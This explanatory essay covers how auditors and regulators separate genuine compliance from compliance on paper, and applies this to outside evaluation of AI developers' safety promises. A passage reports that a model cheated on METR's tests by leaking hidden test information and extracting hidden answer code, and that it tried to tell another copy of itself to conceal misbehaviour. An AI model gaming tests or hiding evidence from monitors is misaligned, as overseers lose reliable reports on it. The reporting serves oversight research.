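# How auditors and regulators tell real compliance from compliance on paper

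## What paper compliance is and what auditors count as evidence

Paper compliance, or hollow compliance, is when a firm has the documents and follows the formal steps a rule requires but doesn't act the way the rule is meant to make it act. Substantive compliance is when the firm does act that way, whether or not anyone is watching. Financial auditors, workplace-safety inspectors and environmental regulators have to tell the two apart, usually from outside the firm and with less information than the firm has. Companies that build advanced AI now pose the same problem, because they have published safety policies that outsiders want to check.

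Suppose a manufacturer wants to stop employees from inventing a supplier and pocketing the money. Each month, its finance manager must check every payment above $50,000 to a new supplier against the contract and the delivery note, then sign a form. Auditors call such a step a control, meaning anything a firm does to prevent or catch a failure. At the end of the year, the file contains all twelve signed forms, but the manager signed them without ever opening an invoice.

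### Four cases

The manager signed the form without doing the review. This is the easiest kind of paper compliance to expose, because the payments, contracts and delivery notes are all genuine. An auditor can repeat the review using the same papers and compare the result with the manager's, a method auditors call re-performance. If three of the payments have no delivery note, the auditor can't rely on the signature as evidence that the manager checked them.

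If the manager reviews the payments carefully in October and November, while the auditors are in the building, but signs without looking for the other ten months, the control is staged. Re-performing the March review would expose this too, because the invoices still exist. But much conduct leaves nothing to re-check. An inspector cannot go back and see whether a roofer wore a harness last March, for example. To check conduct like this, the inspector needs surprise, through either an unannounced inspection or a covert test, in which the inspector poses as an ordinary customer, applicant or user.

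Even a conscientious manager may fail to stop the thefts. She reads every invoice every month, whether or not anyone is watching, but the papers always match because the purchasing clerk who invents the suppliers also writes the contracts and delivery notes. The control is ineffective, and re-performance falsely reassures the auditor, who compares the same papers and agrees with the manager. Two other methods work better. One is a test of design, in which the auditor asks whether a control would work if people carried it out exactly as written. (In a test of operation, the auditor checks whether competent people did carry it out throughout the period.) The other is to look at an outcome indicator, a measure of the harm itself, which in this example is the money lost to suppliers that do not exist.

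Finally, the firm may falsify its records. For example, nobody reviews anything until December, when someone fills in the year's forms, backdates them and makes up invoices to match. A skipped review can resemble falsification, since a signature on an unread form is also untrue, but the practical difference is whether the supporting documents are genuine. Re-performance works with genuine documents, but with forged ones it only reproduces what the forger put there. The auditor then needs a source the forger doesn't control, such as the bank or the haulage company that should have made the delivery.

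### Why firms end up there

US law gives firms a strong reason to collect compliance paperwork. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), by the law professor Kimberly Krawiec, describes the incentive in the federal sentencing guidelines for organisations, which date from 1991. Courts multiplied a base fine by a figure between 0.05 and 4, depending on the firm's culpability score, so a base fine of $10 million could become as little as $500,000 or as much as $40 million. An "effective" compliance programme took three points off the score and could cut the fine by up to 60 per cent. The guidelines also listed the parts of such a programme: a written code of conduct, training, monitoring and auditing, a channel for reporting violations without fear of reprisal, and a senior person in charge.

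A firm can buy everything on that list and still break the law. Krawiec argued that the outward signs of a good programme are "easily mimicked", while courts and regulators find it hard to judge whether a programme works, especially after the event. A firm that profits from breaking the law can therefore reduce its liability and carry on. Honest firms also have to pay for costly structures just to avoid harsh treatment if something goes wrong. Krawiec allowed that most managers are probably sincere.

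Krawiec reviewed studies of ethics codes, compliance programmes designed to meet the guidelines, and diversity training, and found little sign that any of them reduced misconduct. This does not prove that they fail, because a firm with a working programme may uncover more of its own violations and so look worse in the figures than a firm that never checks. Between 1994 and 2001, only two organisations received a lighter sentence for having an effective programme, but Krawiec warned against concluding that firms had ignored the incentive. In a 2000 survey of ethics officers, 53 per cent said that the guidelines had a lot of influence on their organisation's commitment to ethics.

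Sociologists use the word "decoupling" when an organisation's formal policies don't match its daily work. Most have used it for a gap between policy and practice, as with the manager who signs without reading. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that a gap between means and ends is now more common and more damaging. People carry out the policy faithfully, but nobody can tell whether it serves its purpose. The manager who reads every forged delivery note is in this position. According to Bromley and Powell, organisations that try to monitor such work grow more complicated internally, reform themselves continually and often draw resources away from their core goals. They base their claim about how common this is on a critical review of earlier research, not a count of firms. If they are right, though, an auditor who checks more strictly that a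 step took place may reduce the number of skipped steps without removing the useless ones.

Neither gap proves bad faith. *Faking It or Muddling Through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Firms under identical pressure departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons. When local units responded without coordinating across the firm, the departure was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. Inspectors therefore have reason to establish what people did before they consider motive.

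### The three questions prosecutors ask

American prosecutors have to judge compliance programmes in live cases, and the outcome affects whether they charge a company, how large a penalty they seek and what obligations they impose afterwards. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) gives them three questions:

1. Is the programme well designed?
2. Is the company applying it earnestly and in good faith, with enough resources and authority for it to function?
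3. Does it work in practice?

The first is close to an auditor's test of design and the third to a test of operation. Under the second, the department tells prosecutors to probe whether a program is a "paper program". The more useful prompts are about events rather than documents, because a history of abandoned deals is harder to produce than a written policy. Has the company ever stopped or changed a deal because its compliance staff objected? Has anyone used the hotline for reporting misconduct, and does the company test it by following a report from start to finish? How do the tools it gives compliance staff compare with the tools it uses to find new business?

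The Department of Justice acknowledges that the third question is hard to answer. Misconduct does not by itself show that a programme failed, since no programme stops everything, and a programme that caught the misconduct in time for the company to report it has probably worked. It is hard to judge a programme when nobody noticed the misconduct for a long time, because prosecutors must then reconstruct how well the programme was running at the time of the offence, perhaps years earlier.

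The department has since applied the three questions to AI, which federal agencies now call "Super Intelligence" under an executive order of September 2026. On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for judging compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use the technology. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the memorandum behind the guidance directs prosecutors to examine whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided, warned and did, and of what the system did. Prosecutors should also ask whether it was reasonable, given the risks, for a company to choose a service under which the AI provider stores no prompts or outputs. The paper-program test applies to software too, since under a line quoted in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate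 use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), a company cannot show that its programme works merely by limiting what a system has permission to do and telling it to "follow the law".

The memorandum creates no new legal obligations, and Smalley reports that the department told companies it will not act as a "general regulator" of AI. Prosecutors ask a company the three questions when they suspect an offence under existing law. They will not contact a developer just because it quietly stops keeping a voluntary safety promise.

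### What auditors accept as proof

Auditors follow written rules on what counts as evidence, which the prosecutors' three questions do not settle. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of companies listed in the United States. Its *AS 1105* defines audit evidence as all the information an auditor relies on for an opinion, including information that contradicts management, and describes seven procedures for obtaining it.

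| Procedure | What the auditor does | In the payments example |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Examines records or a physical asset | Reads the twelve signed forms |
| Observation | Watches other people carry out a process | Sits beside the manager during the November review |
| Inquiry | Asks knowledgeable people inside or outside the firm | Asks the manager how the review goes |
| Confirmation | Obtains a written reply directly from another party | Writes to the supplier to ask what it delivered and was paid |
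| Recalculation | Checks the arithmetic | Adds up the payments on each form |
| Re-performance | Carries out the control again, independently | Takes the March payments and does the whole review afresh |
| Analytical procedures | Looks for implausible relationships among figures | Compares spending on new suppliers with factory output |

An auditor could complete several rows of this table without learning that the manager never reads an invoice. Reading the forms is a legitimate test, and the board's own example of inspecting records to test a control is looking for evidence of authorisation. However, reading them establishes only that somebody signed. Recalculation confirms that the totals are right, but they would be right whether or not the manager read the invoices.

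The board therefore ranks evidence by how reliable it is. Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company generally outranks evidence that comes only from inside it. Evidence that auditors obtain directly outranks evidence that reaches them through others, and original documents outrank copies. Each person who handles evidence before the auditor sees it has a chance to alter or select it, and the people with most to gain from doing so usually work for the company. The source's independence matters as much as how directly the evidence reaches the auditor, because a supplier who shares in the fraud will confirm any invoice the auditor sends.

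According to the PCAOB, records that a company produces are more reliable when its controls over them work well. This could easily become circular, with the auditor trusting the records because of the controls and the controls because of the records. The standard prevents this by requiring the auditor to test either the accuracy and completeness of the information or the controls over it. A similar rule covers outside information that the company passes on electronically, such as a bank statement that the finance department forwards as a file. The auditor has to find out where the information came from and how the company handled it, then either check it for alterations or test the controls that would prevent them.

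The board states that more evidence of the same type does not compensate for that evidence being poor. If one signed form is no evidence that the manager read the invoices, neither are 120 signed forms. The auditor may test every item, pick out specific ones or draw a sample, but she may not project results from hand-picked items onto the rest. If she checks only the ten largest payments, she learns only about those ten and is unlikely to catch a thief who keeps to sums of $60,000.

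The PCAOB holds that inquiry, or asking company staff, is never enough on its own to support a conclusion that a control works. Staff may lie, but they can also mislead an auditor without meaning to. A manager asked how the monthly review goes will often describe the procedure in the manual, which she knows well, and may sincerely believe that glancing at the totals counts as doing it. Inquiry is still useful because an auditor can investigate further where an answer conflicts with other evidence, and the standard requires auditors to resolve such conflicts.

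The board says observation is limited as evidence because it covers only the time when the auditor is present, and because being watched may change how people do the work. An auditor who sits through the November review learns that the manager can do it properly, but not whether she does so in March.

Ordinary audits are weakest at detecting forgery. The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents. They must take further steps only if something suggests that a document is not authentic or that someone has changed its terms without telling them. A forgery that shows no such signs has a fair chance of going undetected unless the auditor also checks with sources outside the company.

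### What AI developers have promised

An AI developer's counterpart to the payments manual is its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities the developer tests its models for, at what thresholds it acts, and which safeguards it then applies. In February 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed frameworks from companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and in December 2025 it updated a comparison of what such policies have in common. A voluntary White House accord of September 2026 calls, according to Smalley, for rigorous internal controls and for finding and fixing problems quickly. The frameworks differ and the companies revise them, but the promises fall into a few kinds. Outsiders have already documented departures from some of these promises.

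The most familiar promise is to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Some developers let outsiders do part of this testing. In 2026, METR published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A company could keep this promise fully and still miss the danger. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage the risk, because a model can be dangerous before its release. In the terms of the payments example, this would be a fault in the control's design.

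Developers also promise to act when a model reaches a stated threshold, for instance by adding safeguards or holding back its release. The company that wants to sell the model generally sets the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the model has reached it. A signed record of that decision is no more informative than the finance manager's form. To learn more, an outsider would have to see how hard the testers tried to get the model to show the ability being tested, and how the company responded to unwelcome results.

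Security promises are about preventing theft, especially of a model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. A thief who had the weights could run the model. Checking these promises comes closest to ordinary audit work because they depend on controls such as lists of who has access and logs of who used it.

A promise to report incidents is harder to check, because a short list of reports may mean that few incidents happened or that some went unreported. Unlike the manufacturer, an AI developer may also have logs that are false even though no employee has altered them. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that developers should treat the tools that record their systems' actions as critical to security.

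Some developers also publish reports on the risks of their own models. Anthropic issued risk reports in February and August 2026. METR reviewed the sections of both on automated research and development, and the August section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Without such a review, a risk report is only the company's own account, which ranks low as audit evidence. An outside reviewer can test a report's reasoning, but needs access to the company's records, models and staff to test the facts behind it.

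## Re-performing controls

An outside reviewer who has obtained a company's records still has to decide which ones to check and how. Financial auditors follow detailed rules for this, including two PCAOB standards. *AS 2201* covers the audit of a company's controls over financial reporting, which auditors do together with the audit of its accounts. *AS 2301* covers the audit of the accounts, including how to test any control the auditor wants to rely on.

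Auditors test controls in much the same way under AS 2201 and AS 2301, but the periods differ. An opinion under AS 2201 concerns a single date, usually the end of the financial year. If the company fixes a weak control a few months before that date, and the new version has run long enough for the auditor to test it, the old version doesn't count against the opinion. Under AS 2301, the control must have worked for the whole period in which the auditor relies on it. A finance manager who approved invoices without reading them until September, then started reading them, could pass under AS 2201 and fail under AS 2301. An investor may therefore learn little from a clean opinion on controls about how they worked earlier in the year.

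### From one payment to a sample

The auditor usually starts with a walkthrough. She picks one payment to a new supplier, say $80,000 for machine parts, and follows it from the purchase request to the entry in the accounts, using the same documents and software as the company's staff. At each important step she asks the people doing the work what the procedure requires of them, looks at their papers and may redo the step herself. She should also ask about other situations, such as what happens when a delivery note is missing or who does the review when the manager is on holiday. She looks for the points where money could be misdirected and the controls meant to prevent it. She needs to test only the controls that matter to her conclusion.

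The auditor next tests the control's design. The monthly review would fail this test if the purchasing clerk wrote both the contracts and the delivery notes, which a good walkthrough should reveal. The PCAOB says a walkthrough is ordinarily enough to test design. If the design fails, there is little point in checking how faithfully the manager follows it.

If the design is sound, the auditor tests whether the control operates as designed. AS 2201 ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and re-performance. A walkthrough uses all four and can be enough for a low-risk control, but it covers only one payment. For a control against fraud, the auditor will want to test a sample of payments.

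Suppose the manufacturer made 400 payments above $50,000 to new suppliers during the year. The auditor draws 25 at random from the payment ledger rather than the manager's file, partly to find payments that never reached the file. For each one, she gets the contract and delivery note, compares them with the invoice, and decides whether she would have approved the payment. She does this before looking at the manager's decision.

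Under AS 2301, the number of items an auditor needs to test depends on factors such as how often the control operates, how heavily she relies on it, how many lapses she expects and whether a person or a computer performs it. One lapse doesn't automatically make the control ineffective, since the PCAOB accepts that an effective control may sometimes fail, but the auditor has to work out what the lapse means. She needs less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works.

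Auditors must not infer that a control works because they found no errors in the accounts, since the accounts might be correct only because nobody tried to steal that year. They must also vary their tests from year to year, for instance by choosing different months, picking amounts below the usual cut-off or arriving unannounced. A company that knew its auditor always examined the largest payments in November could prepare those and neglect the rest.

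### Why a signature shows so little

A manager's signature on an invoice doesn't show whether the manager read it. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), which represents American audit firms, warns that a sign-off by itself is little or no evidence that a review worked. Auditors should look instead at how the reviewer found and investigated significant differences, and at what the reviewer concluded. In the payments example, the auditor would ask how large a gap between an invoice and a delivery note the manager would query, then look for the queries. If the manager reviewed 400 payments without sending the purchasing department any questions, either the paperwork was unusually accurate or the manager wasn't reading it.

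The board's inspectors, who check a selection of audits, find that auditors often fail to look this closely. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) describes a healthcare company where staff reviewed the differences between the expected and actual cost of inventory. KPMG chose to test this review as a control, but did not evaluate what the reviewers did to check that their information was complete or to decide whether the costs belonged in inventory. At an industrial company, someone had to confirm that staff had tested and approved each change to a computer system before it went live. KPMG did not evaluate how that person confirmed this, which also undermined its test of an automated control that used data from the same system.

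In the case closest to paper compliance, a financial company had an internal team that checked the risk ratings of a sample of commercial loans each year, following a plan approved by the board's audit committee. The team had not finished the year's review for some of the lending units in the plan, and KPMG tested the control without taking this into account.

### The arithmetic of a sample

A short formula shows how much the choice of test matters. Let *d* be the share of reviews that are hollow, and let *s* be the probability that the auditor's test exposes a hollow review when it meets one. A payment drawn at random then has a probability of *ds* of revealing the problem, and 1 − *ds* of revealing nothing. If the draws are independent, all *n* items reveal nothing with probability (1 − *ds*)ⁿ. The chance of exposing at least one hollow review is therefore:

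1 − (1 − *ds*)ⁿ

For a sample of 25, it gives these results:

| Test | *s* | Share of reviews that are hollow (*d*) | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the signed forms | 0 | Any | 0% |
| Reading the signed forms | 0.01 | 20% | 5% |
| Reading the signed forms | 0.01 | 100% | 22% |
| Re-performance | 0.9 | 20% | 99% |
| Re-performance | 0.9 | 2% | 36% |

A larger sample does little to make up for a weak test. If a fifth of the reviews are hollow and reading a signed form exposes a hollow review 1 per cent of the time (*s* = 0.01), an auditor who reads 250 forms has a 39 per cent chance of finding one. Re-performing just three reviews, at *s* = 0.9, gives her a 45 per cent chance. Rare failures require a large sample even with the better test. When only 2 per cent of reviews are hollow, she would have to re-perform about 165 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding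 one.

The figure of 0.9 is too high in the common case where the manager signs without reading but the papers happen to match. The auditor compares them, agrees with the manager and doesn't discover that the review was skipped. If only 5 per cent of payments have papers that don't match, comparing the papers exposes at most 5 per cent of the unread ones, so *s* is at most 0.05. At that value, checking 25 payments gives the auditor a 72 per cent chance of catching a manager who never reads anything and a 22 per cent chance of catching one who skips a fifth. To bring *s* near 0.9, she also needs traces of the review itself, such as the manager's queries or a computer log showing when the manager opened each invoice, though forged papers push *s* back towards zero.

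The same formula gives the highest failure rate compatible with a clean result. Suppose the test is perfect (*s* = 1) and all 25 payments pass. At 95 per cent confidence, the limit is the value of *d* for which (1 − *d*)²⁵ = 0.05, or about 11 per cent. If the true rate were higher, a sample of 25 would come up clean less than one time in twenty. At the 11 per cent limit, about 45 of the 400 payments would have gone unreviewed. With 60 clean items, the limit falls to about 5 per cent.

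A weaker test raises these limits roughly in proportion. At *s* = 0.5, 25 clean items allow a failure rate of about 23 per cent. At *s* = 0.1, they can't rule out any failure rate at this confidence level, because a manager who never read an invoice would still pass 7 per cent of the time. These limits hold only if the auditor draws at random from the whole year. If she takes all 25 payments from November, the result applies only to November.

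### How often control testing fails

The PCAOB's inspectors publish the share of each large audit firm's inspected audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports the latest rates, which the PCAOB released in August 2026.

| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
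| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

These rates cover every serious kind of audit failure, and a large share of those failures involve control testing. Of KPMG's eight deficient audits in 2025, the PCAOB faulted four for insufficient testing of a control's design or operation and four, with some overlap, for failing to test any control that addressed a particular risk. The PCAOB's 2026 report on PwC also lists control testing among the most common deficiencies.

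The six firms in the table are the larger ones. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) puts the rate across all inspected firms at 39 per cent in 2024, down from 46 per cent a year earlier. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports a higher rate for brokerage audits, with inspectors finding faults in 66 per cent of those they examined in 2025.

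Inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky, so the headline rates probably overstate the problem in an average audit. All eight of KPMG's deficient audits were among the 48 that inspectors chose for risk, rather than the 12 they chose at random. In 2024, the board's staff expected to report serious deficiencies in about 19 per cent of randomly chosen audits, compared with 37 per cent of those chosen for risk. But inspectors read only part of each audit and have no direct access to the client's managers or books, so they will miss some failures.

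It is hard to know how much of the sharp fall in 2025 reflects better auditing. EY credited a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, projected from the earlier trend a combined rate of 14 to 17 per cent for the four largest firms. It suggested that the regulator may have grown lax, but acknowledged that this was speculation.

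An audit can be deficient even when the accounts are right, because the auditor may have reached a correct conclusion with too little evidence. Occasionally the conclusion is also wrong. After inspectors examined one BDO audit in 2025, the client restated its accounts and BDO revised its opinion on the client's controls, according to the PCAOB's 2026 report on BDO.

Researchers have also tested companies' reports on their controls by starting with companies whose controls failed. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to report whether their controls over financial reporting are effective, and many must have an auditor check the report. They must disclose any "material weakness", a fault that leaves a reasonable possibility of a significant error in the accounts. In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2012) examined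 what companies had reported about their controls before correcting accounting errors linked to weak controls. According to their 2011 summary of the work, only 32.4 per cent had disclosed a material weakness. The rest had told investors that their controls were effective, and the share disclosing a weakness had declined over time.

Some of those companies, or their auditors, presumably never found the weakness, and others found it but did not report it. Incentives seem to have played a part. Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed outside capital or paid their auditors more for non-audit services. They were more likely to report one when the auditor had put in more effort. Rice and Weber caution that the results may not hold for companies whose weak controls never led to a restatement.

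The same two researchers and Biyu Wu later examined 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. According to Global Compliance News, 134 of them, or about a fifth, had reported material weaknesses before announcing the restatement. The American Accounting Association said the study also found that restating companies were more likely to face penalties if they had previously reported a weakness than if they had not. Calvin (2017), in a study at Duke University, cited earlier research suggesting that auditors fail to discover most material weaknesses. Much of this evidence comes from the law's first years, and the share that goes unreported today could be different. Even so, the evidence is a good reason not to treat an audited statement that controls work as proof that they do.

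### Outside tests of AI models

Some of an AI developer's safety promises rest on controls that an auditor could test in the same way. Suppose a security policy requires a second person to approve anyone's access to a model's weights. The auditor could take the access list directly from the computer system, draw 60 names at random, and check whether each person needed access and what the approver looked at before agreeing. A rule that someone must approve each new model before release resembles the system-change control at KPMG's industrial client. A developer releases few models a year, so the auditor could examine every approval.

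Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to repeat than a check of an invoice's total, because a model may answer the same question differently when asked again, and its score depends on the instructions and tools the testers give it. To re-perform such a test strictly, an outsider would run the developer's own tasks on the same model under the same conditions and compare the scores. In three less strict exercises between October 2025 and June 2026, METR ran its own tests on two models and reviewed the developer's methods for a third. A separate test can reveal a danger that a badly designed company test would miss, but if the two results differ, the outsider can't tell whether the company ran its own test properly.

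In June 2026, METR tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. Its measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

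| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. If a developer published one without its scoring rule, outsiders could not usefully check it.

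METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. By audit standards, those scores are weaker evidence than a result METR had obtained itself.

METR (2026) ran into a different problem when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish an upper limit on what the model could do, but it could not set one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, though it sometimes misread subtle instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. METR said that setting the limit by testing alone would require more hard tasks. Adding tasks that were no harder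 would not have helped, because a model that passes them might also pass much harder ones. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

The third exercise concerned gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish. Anyone could train the published model further for harmful purposes, so OpenAI first tried this itself, aiming to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. OpenAI's report on the model says it stayed below the "High" threshold in the company's framework even after this training. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company asked outsiders to review the methods rather than repeat the work because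 the experiments needed equipment and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have.

METR (2025) and other reviewers received an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, an earlier model that OpenAI had trained the same way. In audit terms, this was a test of design, supported by inquiry and documents. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as highly urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight.

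The review did improve the test. METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark. It mattered especially because o3, an earlier OpenAI model close to the threshold, had beaten human experts on the other three biology tests but not on this one. An earlier version of the benchmark had overstated the models' performance, and OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models.

METR learned less about the threshold itself. When it asked what results would put a model in the "High" category, OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Without that information, a reviewer who can judge whether a test is well made still cannot check whether the company drew the right conclusion from the score.

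### What a faithful re-run needs

An outsider who wants to repeat a developer's test first needs the same version of the model. A public version may refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal shows little about what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received both the final version and a "railfree" one. To repeat the gpt-oss experiments, an outsider would also need the ability to train the model further, the training data, and enough computing power.

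Re-performing a developer's test requires the same test conditions as well as the same model. METR believes that the wording of the tasks and the surrounding instructions can change how often a model cheats. The outsider therefore needs the developer's tasks, instructions, tools, time limits and scoring rules, and the number of attempts it allowed. She also needs a complete list of the tests the developer ran, including any it abandoned. If the developer chooses which results she sees, she is in the same position as an auditor whose client picks which 25 payments to test.

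METR could not have learned from scores alone that GPT-5.6 Sol was cheating. An outside reviewer has to read what the model did and, if possible, its raw chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering), which METR had access to for GPT-5.6 Sol. To check the developer's conclusion as well as its score, the reviewer also needs to know the threshold, preferably one the company disclosed before the test. After the gpt-oss review, METR suggested that developers could regularly share concrete thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before any evaluation that uses them.

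Outside assessors also need to be free to report disagreement. OpenAI's published contract terms require assessors to get written approval before publishing their work, and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and never makes payment depend on the result. METR said it changed none of its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI's review, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. It told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR staff had earlier contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations (METR, 2025).

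Even with full access to a model before release, an evaluator cannot tell whether an apparent drop in misbehaviour means the model has improved or has learned to evade the developer's monitoring. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, and METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported them. If later models appear to misbehave less, METR considers it impossible to determine why with traditional pre-release testing, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

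## Unannounced inspections and covert tests

Auditors cannot use re-performance to test conduct that leaves nothing to re-check, such as the smoke from a factory chimney. An inspection may be little better if the firm knows the date in advance.

Suppose a plant is allowed to release up to 100 kilograms of dust a day, and an inspector measures its emissions every sixth day, on dates the plant knows. The plant runs its filters on those days and releases 90 kilograms, but switches them off on the five days in between to save money and releases 160 kilograms a day. All 61 measurements in the year are accurate and within the limit, yet the plant averages about 148 kilograms a day, and ten more years of measurements on the same schedule would not reveal the excess.

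If the inspector chose days at random, one measurement would have a five in six chance of catching the plant, and two would have a 97 per cent chance. Even if the plant switched off its filters on only one day in twenty, 61 random measurements would have a 96 per cent chance of catching it.

### Air pollution every sixth day

For decades, American air monitoring worked much like an announced inspection. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on particles in outdoor air and decides whether each county meets them. Many monitors use filters that someone has to collect by hand, so to save money the EPA let hundreds of sites measure only every sixth day. It published the dates a year ahead. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days near 1,193 of these sites. Pollution was on average 1.6 per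 cent higher on unmonitored days.

The gap is small, but few other causes would follow a six-day cycle. Zou also found no gap around sites where nobody had a reason to create one, such as those that measured every day or those that followed the six-day calendar for pollutants with no legal limit. When 490 of the six-day sites closed, the gap around them disappeared, apparently because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored.

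The gap also varied with a county's recent pollution. It was more than 7 per cent in months after the county's particle level had exceeded the annual limit, and there was no gap when levels were far below the limit. Zou suspects that local governments contributed, since they see the recent readings, which factories usually don't, and they face penalties if the county fails. Many of them issue public warnings when the air is bad, asking people to drive less and save energy. They were 10 per cent more likely to issue one on a monitored day. The increase amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings Zou studied, so it can't explain the whole gap, but it shows that officials responded to the monitoring schedule.

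The EPA estimated in 1993 that monitoring a site every day cost about $41,000 a year, compared with $21,000 for every sixth day. Around sites that measured every third day, the difference in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days was under 0.3 per cent and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou found signs of gaming at some of them. Random dates would have prevented anyone from knowing the schedule in advance, but the EPA had rejected them as too costly to administer. They also would not stop someone from switching off the monitor. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors for strategic shutdowns and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas.

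### Warnings at the mine gate

US law tries to keep the dates of safety inspections secret. The federal workplace-safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), allows advance notice only in certain situations, and normally no more than 24 hours ahead. Anyone who gives notice without permission faces up to a $1,000 fine, six months in prison, or both. For mines, the law bans advance notice to "any person". *What qualifies as 'advance notice' under the Mine Act?* (Doran and Lopez, 2022) traces the ban to the years before 1977, when people commonly phoned coal mines to say inspectors were on their way.

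The ban did not prevent warnings at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia coal mine owned by Massey Energy, where an explosion killed 29 men in April 2010. Bobbie Pauley, who had worked there as a miner and dispatcher, testified that a guard called her as soon as an inspector arrived on the property, and that she immediately paged the miners underground (Claims Journal, *Massey Warning System Kept Miners a Step Ahead of Inspectors*, 2015). In a review of its own enforcement before the explosion, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA, 2012) found that the warnings had allowed foremen to correct violations before inspectors saw them.

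Coal mine managers have unusually long to react to an unannounced inspection because inspectors have to travel from the main office to places thousands of feet underground. According to the Press Herald, a warning that inspectors had arrived could give miners anywhere from ten minutes to more than an hour before the inspectors reached the coal face. In that time, they could hide poor ventilation or a disabled methane monitor.

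Massey denied giving illegal warnings. The mine's superintendent, Gary May, later admitted conspiring to give them, to falsify record books and to alter the ventilation before inspectors could get underground, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. Prosecutors also charged the former president of another Massey subsidiary over warnings at other mines, according to ISHN's *Mining exec charged for giving "heads up" on MSHA inspections* (2012).

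Advance warnings of inspections continued after the disaster. In March 2012 a truck driver reportedly used his radio to warn another West Virginia mine that inspectors had arrived. The inspectors still found 14 violations, including the warning itself, according to ISHN's *Illegal and advance notice of mine inspections still going on*. The regulator's head, Joseph Main, said advance notice still occurred "too often in the coalfields".

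### How much more a surprise visit finds

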